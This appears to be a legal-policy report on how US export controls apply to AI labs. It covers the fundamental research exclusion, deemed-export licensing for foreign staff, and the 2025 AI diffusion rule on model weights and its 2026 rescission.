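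Fixed delays are harder to judge. BIS's proposed rule would have required that researchers be free to publish without restriction "or delay", but BIS dropped those two words after a commenter pointed out that papers are often late for reasons unrelated to their content. That change helps a team whose paper is waiting for a busy editor. A company that holds every paper for six months to keep a lead over its competitors has a weaker case, because the delay is a restriction for proprietary reasons. The cautious course would be to treat the results as subject to the EAR until the six months are over.

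### A project whose results management may withhold

A project does not qualify as fundamental research if management can keep its results as trade secrets, even if the researchers expect management to allow publication. BIS says this holds even when the sponsor would need the researcher's voluntary cooperation to keep the results secret.

Section 734.8 treats the technology as the product of fundamental research once all the restrictions have expired or the company has removed them. In the laser example, once the scientist has cleared the company's review, the information is outside the EAR even before publication, provided the scientist is free to publish all of it and intends to.

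The date of clearance therefore matters. If an alignment researcher explains a new method to a visitor from abroad in March and the company clears the paper in June, the method was still subject to the EAR when they spoke. The conversation may have been lawful anyway, since most such methods need no licence, but the researcher cannot rely on the exclusion.

A company can avoid much of this uncertainty by committing in writing, at the start of a project, to let the team publish its results and to limit any later review to patents and to secrets the company supplied. Many managers would refuse, probably because the company would give up the chance to keep a valuable discovery to itself.

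### A government-funded project with limits on publication

A federally funded project can still qualify as fundamental research, even with some of the limits that come with the funding. In 2016 BIS moved the substance of its old section on national-security controls into a note to section 734.8. Technology from a project under such controls still counts as the result of fundamental research if the researchers have satisfied all the controls and are free to publish. A general reminder in the contract that export laws exist, or that the government may classify information, does not count as such a control.

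BIS illustrates the rule with a team that studies anthrax bacteria and accepts a national-security review of its papers. If the team follows the review procedure, its work remains fundamental research. Any information the government restricts becomes subject to the EAR, but the rest of the methods and results do not. If the team shares results without the review it agreed to, those results are also subject to the EAR.

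A private AI lab with a federal grant to test models for biological risks could follow the same procedure. It would submit the paper, publish the parts the government clears, and treat any restricted passages as subject to the EAR. A lab without a grant could also submit a paper to the government voluntarily. Section 734.8 treats that research as intended for publication when the lab releases it in line with the review and any resulting controls. This rule is more generous than the one for company reviews, and it lets a lab ask officials about a dangerous finding without giving up the exclusion for the whole paper.

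Conditions on federal research money are becoming more common. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) describes NSDD-189 as still current but under political pressure, mainly because of worries about China. One proposed amendment to the 2026 defence bill, which Congress did not enact, would have required universities to track some researchers on Pentagon-funded projects after they left and to report any later work with designated foreign entities to the Commerce Department. Most of the measures the firm describes apply to universities and other recipients of federal money, so they would affect a lab that pays for its own safety research mainly through its academic partners.

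### Holding back part of the work

Teams often publish most of a project and keep the rest private. Keeping a result secret can make it subject to the EAR, as with the San Francisco researcher's memo, but BIS explains in its FAQs that only the withheld information changes status.

The reason for withholding research results makes no difference. BIS specifically includes information that researchers leave out of a paper because of security concerns. If a team publishes a study of attacks that make models ignore their safety training but removes the most effective attack so that criminals cannot copy it, the removed material becomes subject to the EAR if it is technology or software.

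The change is not retroactive. If the team was free to publish in April, explained the attack to a colleague in Paris that month and decided in May to withhold it, the April conversation does not become an export that needed a licence. But the team has to consider the EAR before discussing the attack with the colleague again.

The rule on partial withholding protects only a team that was free to publish and then chose to keep something back. If management could withhold the results from the beginning, the team was never free to publish, so the rule does not protect its earlier conversations.

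A company that changes its mind again can still publish. The FAQs are more permissive about selective events than section 734.7 suggests. BIS treats an invitation-only conference as open provided all technically qualified people are eligible to attend, the organisers select among them on scientific merit, and attendees may take notes.

### Commercial secrecy and EAR99

To judge whether a lab's safety research qualifies as fundamental research, one would start with the clause in its publication policy that sets out who may refuse permission to publish and on what grounds. A long list of published papers is weaker evidence, because the lab may have blocked others. Employment contracts also matter, since a public promise of openness means little if each researcher has agreed to keep all results confidential until the company releases them. Policies may differ between teams, so a company's interpretability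 research could qualify while its training research does not.

All this supports the argument that commercial secrecy leaves private labs with only a narrow exclusion. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves both its safety and its value as a product, so management has good reason to reserve the right to keep the method secret from competitors. If management reserves that right, no exclusion covers the team's results until management clears them for publication. The fundamental research exclusion then adds coverage only for the short period between clearance and publication, because the published-information exclusion would cover the results after that.

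That is a fair reading of the rules, but losing the exclusion often has little practical effect. An unpublished alignment method is normally EAR99, so a researcher at a secretive lab can usually discuss it with a colleague in Toronto just as a researcher at an open lab can, though with more paperwork.

The letter to Anthropic in June 2026 weakened this reply. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the company's models were under no export restrictions before the letter. Commerce had used similar letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment. Mayer Brown explains that the military-intelligence provision behind the letter covers "any item subject to the EAR" when BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion, even if the item is not on the control list. Mayer Brown also suggests that BIS could create an entry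 for AI models under 0Y521, a holding category on the list.

The controls on Anthropic's models, since withdrawn, restricted access to the models, not alignment methods. But EAR99 status does not protect against a letter of this kind, because EAR99 items are still subject to the EAR. The results of fundamental research are not subject to the EAR, so a letter relying on the military-intelligence provision could not restrict them. Letting safety researchers publish freely therefore gives a lab some protection against a sudden change in licensing policy, which it would not have if it kept the same work secret.

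## When does a lab need a licence to share technology with foreign staff?

Even a team that publishes all its findings works with material it will never publish, such as its employer's training code or the plans for a new chip. That material stays subject to the EAR, and foreign colleagues will see some of it. Under the deemed-export rule, showing it to them in a San Francisco office can require the same licence as sending it to their home country.

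According to BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which predate 2013, a company needs a licence to transfer controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States if sending that technology to the person's home country would require one. The requirement depends on both the home country and the technology, so a lab can't clear an employee once for everything.

### Who is a foreign person, and from which country?

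A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (a green-card holder) or a protected person, such as a refugee or someone with asylum. BIS applies the rule regardless of visa type, to tourists, students, visiting scholars and diplomats as well as employees. An engineer on an H-1B, the main temporary visa for skilled workers, remains a foreign person while the government considers their green-card application.

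Under section 734.13, BIS goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. One example in BIS's answers is an Indian national who has become a permanent resident of the United Kingdom. BIS treats that person as British for licensing purposes for as long as they keep that residency, whether they are in Britain, visiting a German factory or in the United States. BIS also treats an Indian who becomes a British citizen as British, even if they keep their Indian citizenship, because the British citizenship is more recent.

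BIS departs from this approach only in unclear cases, for example if there are signs that someone is involved in a missile or nuclear programme. A company can then ask the agency to decide. According to BIS's *Deemed exports*, officials look at the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties to determine which country the person is more closely connected to.

The arms rules are also stricter about citizenship and residency. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that under the ITAR, a release counts as an export to every country where the person has ever been a citizen or is now a permanent resident. A lab whose work falls under both sets of rules has to check the same employee's citizenship and residency separately under each.

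### The argument over country of birth

The test in the EAR is simple to apply but open to criticism. For example, it treats someone who grew up and trained in Tehran as Canadian if they became a Canadian citizen last year.

An older version of the regulation, which the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* reproduces, referred to a foreign national's "home country or countries" without saying which one counted, so BIS chose between them as a matter of policy. In November 2004, BIS added a note to *"Deemed Export" Questions and Answers* because the preamble to some new licence exceptions had misstated its policy on citizenship, which had not changed.

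In 2005, after criticism from the Commerce Department's inspector general, BIS asked for comments on basing the licence requirement on a person's country of birth instead. A Canadian citizen born in Tehran would then have been treated as Iranian. Companies and universities would also have had to check the birthplaces of people who had long been citizens of allied countries, and many objected. BIS withdrew the idea in 2006 and appointed an outside committee to study the whole system.

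The committee reported in December 2007 that the deemed-export system no longer served its purpose well, and proposed replacing it with stronger protection for a shorter list of technologies. It also criticized the citizenship test and wanted officials to consider a person's birthplace, earlier countries of residence and past activities as well as current citizenship. BIS never replaced the system in that way, and in 2016 it wrote the most-recent-country test into section 734.13.

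A recently acquired passport is weak evidence of someone's loyalties, but so is a birthplace, and an employer can at least check the passport.

### What amounts to a release

Under section 734.15, an inspection counts as a release only if it "reveals" technology or source code to a foreign person. A visitor learns nothing about how to build servers by walking past a rack of them, but might learn a good deal by studying the circuit diagram on an engineer's screen.

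AI labs often give new staff access to a large shared repository on their first day, which is awkward because handing over a password can require authorisation. If a new employee never opens the folder with the chip designs, the designs have not been revealed to them. But the lab would have to show that, probably from its access logs, and it is easier to keep the folder closed to people who may need a licence.

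The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, and BIS's reason for having the rule helps to explain why. BIS believes no method of passing on sensitive know-how works better than having people work side by side in a laboratory. A person can learn from source code how a program works and take that knowledge home, but running the compiled version mostly shows them what it does. A foreign engineer can therefore run a compiled program in the San Francisco office without a deemed export, though emailing the same program to London is still an export.

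Section 734.17 defines export separately for encryption source code. The definition covers sending the code abroad or transferring it to a foreign country's embassy or affiliate, but not showing it to an ordinary foreign employee in the United States. An unpublished technical document on how to build the encryption is technology, however, so the normal rule applies to it.

Whether model weights are technology or software matters here, because software can be the subject of a deemed export only if it is source code. BIS called the weights technology in its 2025 diffusion rule, which had separate terms for foreign employees.

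A second version of the rule applies to labs with offices abroad. If a London office shows US technology to a British employee, the lab needs to consider only the export to Britain. If the office shows it to an employee from a third country, that is a "deemed reexport" to the employee's country and may need a separate licence. Section 734.20 exempts some deemed reexports.

### What could need a licence at an AI lab

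Most of what an alignment team handles is EAR99 or outside the EAR, so technology that may require a licence usually comes from elsewhere in the company. Several of the largest AI developers design their own chips, and the files for an advanced processor can fall under ECCN 3E001, which covers technology for developing or producing many kinds of controlled electronics. ECCN 4E001 is a similar entry for computers and could apply to the unpublished design of a server built around such chips. Security teams may hold encryption technology under 5E002, although a licence exception lets American companies share much of it with their own foreign employees. They may also hold controlled technology for building certain hacking tools.

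An alignment researcher could come across any of these. Someone studying whether hardware could report how much training a model has received may need a chip's design files. Someone testing how well the company protects its model weights might read the plans for the security system.

### Running experiments on a controlled chip

A lab generally doesn't need a licence for foreign staff just because they use chips that BIS controls, as nearly every AI researcher does.

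The deemed-export rule covers only technology and source code, not commodities such as chips. A lab can therefore let a Chinese colleague use or hold a controlled processor in California without making a deemed export of the chip. However, sharing controlled information about the chip with that colleague could be a deemed export.

Some control-list entries cover information for the "use" of a product. The EAR define "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. According to BIS's archived *Deemed Exports FAQs*, information must cover all six to count as "use" technology for deemed-export licensing, so instructions that only explain how to run a program on a chip would not qualify.

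A researcher who submits a training job learns how to operate the machine and perhaps how to deal with an error message. A user manual that also covers installation and routine checks would still not meet the definition if it did not explain how to overhaul and refurbish the machine. In 2005 BIS also considered changing "and" to "or" in the definition, which would have made a single activity enough, but it dropped that idea too.

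This reading has two limits. BIS can name a single activity, such as repair, in a particular entry, and the lab must then follow that entry. The six-part test applies only to "use", not to information for developing or producing a chip, so sharing one page of a design file may be enough to require a licence.

That makes the rules harder to apply to engineers who optimise low-level code for a particular processor. The chip's maker may give them confidential documents about its internal design. A published programming guide is outside the EAR, but an unpublished description of the circuits could be development technology, even if the engineer only wants to make a training run faster.

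### How the advanced-chip rules treat foreign staff

The October 2022 controls on advanced chips were meant to keep the chips, and the knowledge of how to make them, away from China's military. But for the most part, they do not stop an American company from showing the designs to a Chinese engineer.

In June 2026, paragraph (a)(6) of eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability* required licences for advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them, some chipmaking equipment and the related software and technology. Paragraph (a)(6)(iv) exempted deemed exports and deemed reexports. A company therefore needed a licence to send the design of an advanced AI chip to Shanghai, but paragraph (a)(6) did not require one to show that design to a Chinese citizen in California.

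The exemption applies only to that set of requirements. BIS also controls these items for anti-terrorism reasons, according to its answers on the 2022 rule, which National Law Review reproduces. Those controls have no exemption for deemed exports, and they matter for nationals of countries such as Iran rather than China. If a design also falls under an entry with national-security controls, the lab has to check those separately.

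BIS has since treated some newer technology more strictly. ECCN 3E905, for example, covers technology for developing or producing chips with gate-all-around transistors, which chipmakers use in some of their most advanced products. In these transistors, the gate, which switches the current, surrounds the channel that the current flows through. Deemed exports of this technology are exempt from the licence requirement unless the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency is in a country in Group D:1 or D:5. China is in both groups. A similar limit applies to several kinds of quantum technology.

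The same paragraph protects many people who already worked for an affected company on 6 September 2024. The protection also covers later versions of the technology they work with. For gate-all-around technology, it excludes nationals of the D:1 and D:5 countries, and the section refers to a separate general licence for them.

*Management Alert* (Scott, 2023), a memorandum from the Commerce Department's inspector general's office, warned that the broad exemption in paragraph (a)(6) could let controlled chip technology reach China's military. BIS told the office that it relied partly on companies' own systems for tracking what foreign employees could see, but it did not check whether those systems worked. Without licence applications, BIS also lost the chance to vet these employees before companies shared the technology with them.

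BIS deliberately left out deemed exports. It consulted the National Security Council, and the Departments of Defense, State and Energy cleared the decision. The agencies concluded that requiring licences for Chinese employees could damage American companies' ability to innovate, which the Export Control Reform Act requires the government to consider. Companies also have their own reasons to guard valuable designs.

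Scott acknowledged all this but did not think it removed the risk. His memorandum described how leaks could happen but did not identify any that had. It also noted a long history of complaints. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that Commerce monitor whether licence holders followed the security conditions in their deemed-export licences. In 2011 the office found that Commerce still had no programme to do so.

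The full audit followed in September 2024. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats from China's Military-Civilian* (2024) concluded that BIS's process for approving licences to China was adequate but that the agency had not minimised the risk of unauthorised releases. The auditors reviewed 76 of 17,801 approved applications and found none that BIS had approved contrary to the regulations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*. The law firm adds that BIS declined to draw up the risk-reduction plan the inspector general wanted. The exemption was still in the regulations almost two years later.

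The exemption covers only what a company shares with people inside the United States (or, for deemed reexports, inside another country). If a Chinese engineer in California emails a controlled chip design to a friend in Shanghai, that is an ordinary export and the normal licence requirement applies.

### Three new members of an alignment team

Suppose three people join an alignment team in San Francisco: a Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa, an Iranian citizen with a green card and a British citizen on a work visa. The team's shared drive holds the company's unpublished training code, which is EAR99, and design files for an AI chip the company is developing. The chip would come under ECCN 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, so the files fall under 3E001.

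| New colleague | Unpublished training code | Chip-design files |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen, H-1B visa | Deemed export to China, normally no licence | No licence under the advanced-chip rules, but one may be necessary for gate-all-around technology or under another control |
| Iranian citizen, green card | Not an export | Not an export |
| British citizen, work visa | Deemed export to the United Kingdom, normally no licence | Deemed export to the United Kingdom, normally no licence |

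The Iranian citizen's case is the simplest. She is a permanent resident, so the EAR do not treat her as a foreign person, and under section 734.18 sharing technology with her in the United States is not an export. Her colleagues can show her anything the EAR would let them show an American. But if she takes a laptop containing the chip designs on a visit to her family in Tehran, she is exporting the designs to Iran.

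If she were on an H-1B visa instead, showing her the chip files would be a deemed export to Iran, and the lab would need a licence under the anti-terrorism controls. The lab would also need to check the Treasury's sanctions on Iran before showing her even the training code.

The lab normally needs no licence to share the training code with the Chinese citizen, because the control list has no entry for it. The lab has to check what the chip files contain. The exemption for deemed exports covers files that relate only to the 3A090 chip. If any files explain how to make gate-all-around transistors, the lab needs a licence or another authorisation before he sees them. It could instead move those files to a folder he cannot open, and he could probably do his alignment work without them.

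The answer could be different if he had become a permanent resident of Canada before moving to California and had kept that status, because every release to him would then count as an export to Canada.

The need for a licence can also depend on whether the researcher still works for an organisation on the Entity List. In one answer, BIS says an American company may hire an Indian national who used to work for a listed organisation, and needs a licence only for technology that would need one for India. In another, the Indian national is on sabbatical from a listed organisation that still employs him. BIS treats a release to him as a release to his employer, so a licence is needed even for technology that is not otherwise controlled for India. If the Chinese researcher were on leave from a listed university, the same reasoning could apply to the EAR99 training code.

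The British citizen's case is usually the easier of the two that involve a deemed export. The licence requirement for gate-all-around technology does not apply to British nationals in the United States, and the main regional-stability controls do not require a licence for exports to Britain. The lab should still record its reasoning.

### The visa form

A lab usually has to consider these questions before the employee arrives. To hire someone on an H-1B visa, an employer files Form I-129 with the immigration service, and the form includes a certification on export controls. The certification also applies to L-1 visas for transfers within a company and O-1A visas for people with extraordinary ability in fields such as science.

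The employer certifies that it has reviewed the EAR and the ITAR and concluded either that it needs no licence to release the technology the person will work with, or that it needs one and will keep the person away from that technology until it has the licence. Signing the form does not grant permission to share technology, and the immigration service does not issue the export licence.

Large labs often hire people before deciding which team they will join, which makes the certification harder to get right. If a researcher starts on model behaviour and moves to hardware security a year later, the lab may need a new analysis, even if its original answer on the form was correct. Some foreign staff, such as students working at a lab on a student visa, do not need an I-129, but the deemed-export rule still applies to them.

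### Applying for a licence

The company, not the employee, applies to BIS for the licence. The application includes the employee's citizenship, background and work history, and BIS expects much of this to come from a CV. Where BIS requires a technology control plan, it looks for management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. For a chip-design folder, the plan might describe who can grant access and how the company would detect unusual downloads.

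BIS can refer the application to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, whose roles the Government Accountability Office (GAO) describes in a 2025 review of the licensing system. The departments then have 30 days to make a recommendation, according to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. If they disagree, the case goes to an interagency operating committee and then, if necessary, to a more senior one. The agencies can pause the time limit in a few situations, such as while waiting for the applicant to answer a question.

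BIS publishes little about how long a lab can expect to wait for a deemed-export licence for a new hire. It processed about 30,500 applications of all kinds in calendar 2025, in an average of 62 days, up from 60 in 2024, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025. The report's main text does not separate deemed exports from shipments of goods. BIS does compile figures on deemed exports, but the latest set it listed as of April 2024 covered only 2018 to 2022.

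Licensing overall has slowed since 2023. In fiscal 2023, BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications in an average of 38 days and approved 85 per cent of them, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. The other 15 per cent were not necessarily all denied. BIS can also return an application without a decision, often because the applicant has not supplied enough information, according to CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices*. The approval rate therefore depends on whether returned applications are counted.

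BIS calls its pace expeditious, notes that 62 days is well under the 90-day benchmark in the law, and says that a 43-day government shutdown slowed its reviews. In a July 2026 letter to BIS, posted on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), critics blame the delay on the loss of roughly a fifth of Commerce's staff and cite reports that officials were holding routine applications indefinitely. An average would reveal little about those applications, because BIS includes an application in its processing figures only after finishing with it.

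Even 62 days is a long time for a lab to keep a new researcher out of part of a project. The lab must delay the work, divide the project so that the person can start on something else, or withhold the controlled files. Withholding the files is often the most practical option for alignment work. But according to BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*, many deemed-export licences go to people conducting scientific research, so an application from a research team would not be unusual.

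### What happens when a company gets it wrong

In 2014 Intevac, a California company that made equipment for manufacturing hard disks, agreed to pay $115,000 to settle a case with BIS. The agency alleged that Intevac had given a Russian employee access to controlled drawings and manufacturing know-how without a licence, and had failed to prevent further releases after learning that it needed one. A company that has applied for a required licence still may not release the technology while it waits for a decision.

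That penalty was small compared with those in BIS's largest recent cases, which involve sales to foreign organisations. In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials for sending chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List. But the law does not set a lower maximum for deemed exports. In 2023 the inspector general's office gave the maximum administrative penalty as the greater of $353,534 (a figure that rises with inflation) and twice the transaction's value. BIS can also deny a company the right to export. Criminal violations carry up to 20 years in prison and fines of up to $1 million.

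The value of a transaction is harder to determine when technology is shared in conversation than when a machine is exported. The two ways of calculating a penalty could give very different amounts for a chip design that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

### Why a lab can't simply refuse to hire foreigners

The EAR do not require a lab to hire only US citizens. BIS describes them as a control on technology, and says they neither prohibit nor regulate the hiring of foreign nationals. A lab may employ anyone with the right to work in the US, provided it gets a licence before it releases technology that needs one.

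A citizens-only policy could also break the law. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars most employers from discriminating by citizenship status against US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most green-card holders. BIS's definition of a protected person refers to the same section of the act. The EAR let a company share technology with all these people as freely as with a citizen, so export controls are no reason to turn them away.

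In April 2023 the Justice Department published guidance on this conflict, advising employers to keep export checks separate from verifying that a new employee may work in the United States. An employer may ask about citizenship or immigration status to find out whether it needs a licence. But when it verifies someone's right to work, it may not use the export rules as a reason to demand particular documents, because the law lets the employee choose which of the acceptable documents to show.

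The department announced a settlement with General Motors at the same time. It had found that the company combined the two processes and required green-card holders to show an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment. General Motors didn't need the passport for its export check, because a green card shows that someone is not a foreign person under the EAR. The company agreed to pay $365,000 in civil penalties and to separate the two processes.

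People on temporary visas have less protection. The act's ban on citizenship-status discrimination in hiring does not cover H-1B holders, so a lab has more freedom to decide not to seek an export licence for a particular job. Other civil-rights law still forbids discrimination based on national origin. A lab would have a job-related reason for turning down a Chinese engineer if the job required gate-all-around technology and the lab could not wait for a licence. Refusing to consider any Chinese applicant for its alignment team would be much harder to defend, especially if nearly all the team's files were EAR99.

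## What did the 2025 AI diffusion rule change, and what remains of it?

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI diffusion rule, which added the weights of the most advanced closed AI models to the export control list. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* describes these as the first export controls on model weights. The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule, and BIS has since deleted the entry for weights. The rule is still worth reading closely because anyone who drafts another US control on weights will probably start from it.

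### The chip rules in outline

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) mostly concerned advanced chips. It required a licence to send them anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the country. Companies based in 18 listed countries and territories, including Britain, Canada, Japan and Taiwan, could generally buy the chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. The rule kept the existing strict limits on China and other countries under a US arms embargo. It capped the computing power that every other country could import under licence between 2025 and 2027, although small orders were exempt and approved data centres could buy more.

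The same list of 18 also largely determined who could receive model weights.

### What the entry for weights covered

ECCN 4E091 covered the weights (listed as "parameters") of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Fine-tuning, which is further training after the main run, counted towards the total, but collecting and cleaning the data did not.

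BIS required a licence to send these weights to any country. It set the threshold at 10^26 training operations because companies were already storing the weights of smaller models all over the world and foreign developers had similar models, so controlling them would have achieved little. Experts across the government agreed that the next generation of models would make it much easier to do things that threaten national security.

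The entry's example of how to count operations uses a model with a single layer and N weights. Running one item of training data forward through the layer takes N multiplications and N additions, or 2N operations. Working backwards to calculate how to adjust each weight takes another 4N, for a total of 6N operations per item and 6ND for a dataset of D items. In a language model, the items are tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

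Take a dense model, meaning one that uses all its weights on every token, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is a little over a third of the threshold. A dense model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens comes out above it:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

The larger model would have crossed the threshold after about 16.7 trillion tokens. Parameter count alone does not determine whether a model crosses it, because the entry counts training operations and many large models use only part of the network for each token. If a trillion-parameter model used only 100 billion parameters per token, training it on the same 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, well under the threshold.

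### How open models moved the line

The entry did not cover published weights, which are outside the EAR generally. If a company trained an open model further and kept the result private, a note to the entry left the new weights uncontrolled unless the extra training exceeded the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the training operations. (The preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the note is part of the regulation.) Perkins Coie reads the percentage as a share of all the training, old and new. On that reading, a company that started from an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations could have added about 6.7 × 10^25 of its own before the control applied.

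A second note tied the threshold to the most advanced open model. The control did not apply to a closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match that open model on a range of common benchmarks using the most efficient published methods. If matching the open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have been exempt, even though it exceeded the original threshold.

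BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to divert a closed model's weights when they could download a better model. The note counted open models from any country, so a strong enough release from a Chinese company would have loosened the American control. The note also protected exporters because, once someone had worked out the number of operations, later improvements in training methods were not supposed to lower it.

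Someone had to do that calculation, which is much harder than computing 6ND. An exporter could rely on any published guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to classify the model.

### Weights trained abroad

BIS also applied the control to model weights trained in other countries if the data centre used advanced chips subject to the EAR. The Commerce Department already claimed jurisdiction over many foreign-made chips because manufacturers used American technology to produce them, and BIS considered training above 10^26 operations impossible without advanced chips.

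If a French company had trained a large closed model in Paris on controlled chips, it would have needed US permission to send the weights to a Brazilian bank, even if no American had worked on the model. An exception would have covered sending them to another French company. The rule would still have applied to the model after fine-tuning on uncontrolled chips.

BIS also warned cloud companies about renting out computers in the United States. If a customer training a model above the threshold had a parent company based outside the listed countries, the cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. According to the National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*, this was an attempt to close a loophole that let Chinese companies train models on rented American machines, and the rule's withdrawal reopened it.

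### Foreign staff at American labs

Most foreign staff could have worked with closed weights without a licence. The main licence requirement did not apply to deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of any nationality if their organisation, or its ultimate parent, had its headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 listed places. An American lab could therefore have given the weights of its best model to a Chinese citizen on its permanent staff in San Francisco, but it would have needed a licence to send the weights to Shanghai.

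The preamble describes the exemption as covering anyone such an organisation employs, but the regulation's wording is narrower, and a summer intern or visiting fellow would have had trouble qualifying. The exemption also lifted only the regional-stability control. BIS controlled the weights for anti-terrorism reasons too, and required a licence for Iran, Syria and North Korea, so a lab would still have needed a licence before giving the weights to an Iranian citizen on a work visa.

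### Safety institutes and outside researchers

For a researcher outside the lab, the result depended mainly on where their employer had its headquarters.

| Person or organisation seeking access | Position under the rule |
|---|---|
| Government safety institute in London | No licence, if it stored the weights securely enough |
| British institute's branch in Singapore | No licence, on the same condition |
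| University or government institute based in Singapore | Licence needed, and BIS would normally refuse |
| University in Beijing | Licence needed, and BIS would normally refuse |
| Foreign citizen permanently employed by an American evaluation group, working in the US | Normally no licence |
| Anyone using the model through an app or programming interface | No new restriction |

The exception that helped the London institute required a storage facility that met three of BIS's security guidelines for data centres. BIS delayed those guidelines until January 2026. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that if an institute in a listed country could not use the exception and applied for a licence, BIS would presume approval. BIS would presume denial for institutes in other countries.

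Under a presumption of denial, an institute in Singapore could still have tried to persuade BIS that it was trustworthy and had good security. But it would have started at a disadvantage because Singapore was not a listed country, regardless of how well the institute could test models. BIS chose the listed countries partly for their measures against diversion and partly because their companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served American and allied interests.

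However, BIS said that the rule placed no new limits on access through user applications and programming interfaces (last row of the table), so a tester in Singapore could still have asked a model thousands of dangerous questions and scored the answers. Work that needs the weights would have been harder, including most interpretability research and tests of how easily someone could strip out a model's safety training. The institute could have asked the lab to run such an experiment on the lab's own machines and send back the results, because results are not model weights.

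A foreign doctoral student visiting an American lab is the hardest case. The exemption for permanent regular employees did not specify that the lab had to be the employer, so a foreign scientist with a permanent post at an American university had a good claim to it, but the student probably did not. The lab could have avoided the problem by keeping the weights on a server that the student could query but not copy from, though whether this was enough access for the research would depend on the project.

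### Alignment papers and small safety models

The entry covered only a model's learned parameters, not its architecture, its training code or descriptions of training methods. It therefore did not change the status of alignment papers, published or not.

A technical note about training data made the rule harder to apply to the small models that safety researchers build. If more than ten per cent of a model's training operations used unpublished data that another model had generated, the developer also had to count the operations spent generating that data. If the other model's weights were unpublished too, the developer also had to count the operations used to train it.

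Suppose a team trains a small classifier to spot requests for help with weapons, using examples written mostly by a closed model above the threshold of 10^26 operations. If the team kept the examples private, the large model's operations would have counted toward the classifier's total, even if the team trained the classifier on a single chip in an afternoon. The classifier's weights would then have needed a licence or an exception to leave the country, unless open models had already raised the threshold.

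BIS presumably wanted to catch companies that copy a large model by training a smaller one on its answers, but the note had no exemption for safety tools. It might even have covered probes, which are tiny models trained on a larger model's internal signals, if those signals counted as data that the model "generated". A team could have avoided the note by publishing the examples, or avoided the whole entry by publishing the classifier, but a company that uses a classifier to block attackers may have good reasons not to publish either.

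### The withdrawal

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. According to Kirkland & Ellis (2025), the department planned a formal notice of rescission and a replacement, and the rules that predated January 2025 stayed in effect.

Steptoe reports that the administration justified dropping the rule by saying it would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. Industry and several American partners and allies had also protested. These objections apply much more to the chip caps than to the control on weights. The caps limited how much computing power friendly countries could buy, while the weights control affected a handful of developers who seldom hand over their weights to anyone. Because the administration dropped both together, its decision is little evidence of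 whether it would have rejected a control on weights alone.

Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) advised companies in January to prepare for the rule, arguing that the policy concerns behind it would continue to motivate Trump officials. The advice about the rule proved wrong, but the prediction about those concerns was closer to right, given the chip restrictions and the letter to Anthropic that followed in 2026.

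The rule's text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months after officials were told not to enforce it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) listed the rescission only as a planned rulemaking in the Federal Register's record. During that time, a lab that wanted to send model weights abroad was still formally subject to a licence requirement, despite a public promise that it would not be enforced. Most labs could accept this, but a cautious general counsel might not have liked it, because an agency can change its enforcement policy much faster than its rules.

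### The position in December 2026

BIS formally rescinded the diffusion rule in an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS states in the new rule that the diffusion rule "has never been enforced". Morrison Foerster reports that the new rule removed most of the diffusion rule but kept an exception for chip manufacturers and worldwide US jurisdiction over certain foreign-made chips.

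Under the replacement, an exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Total processing performance is a measure of chip speed that BIS adds up across the data centre and any others linked to it. Separately, BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though American-owned buyers can be excluded, subject to reporting.

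This could affect safety research indirectly. If a Chinese institute rents a large cluster in Malaysia to train models for alignment experiments, the data centre may need a licence to serve it. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, but the exemption would not cover this work. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, so details such as the limit may change.

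The control list currently has no entry specifically for model weights. Unpublished weights are probably EAR99, if they count as technology or software at all. Commerce can still impose a requirement on a single company by letter, as it did with Anthropic. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let BIS control remote use, would not by itself put weights back on the list. BIS could add them by regulation, as it did in 2025.

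### The arguments over controlling weights

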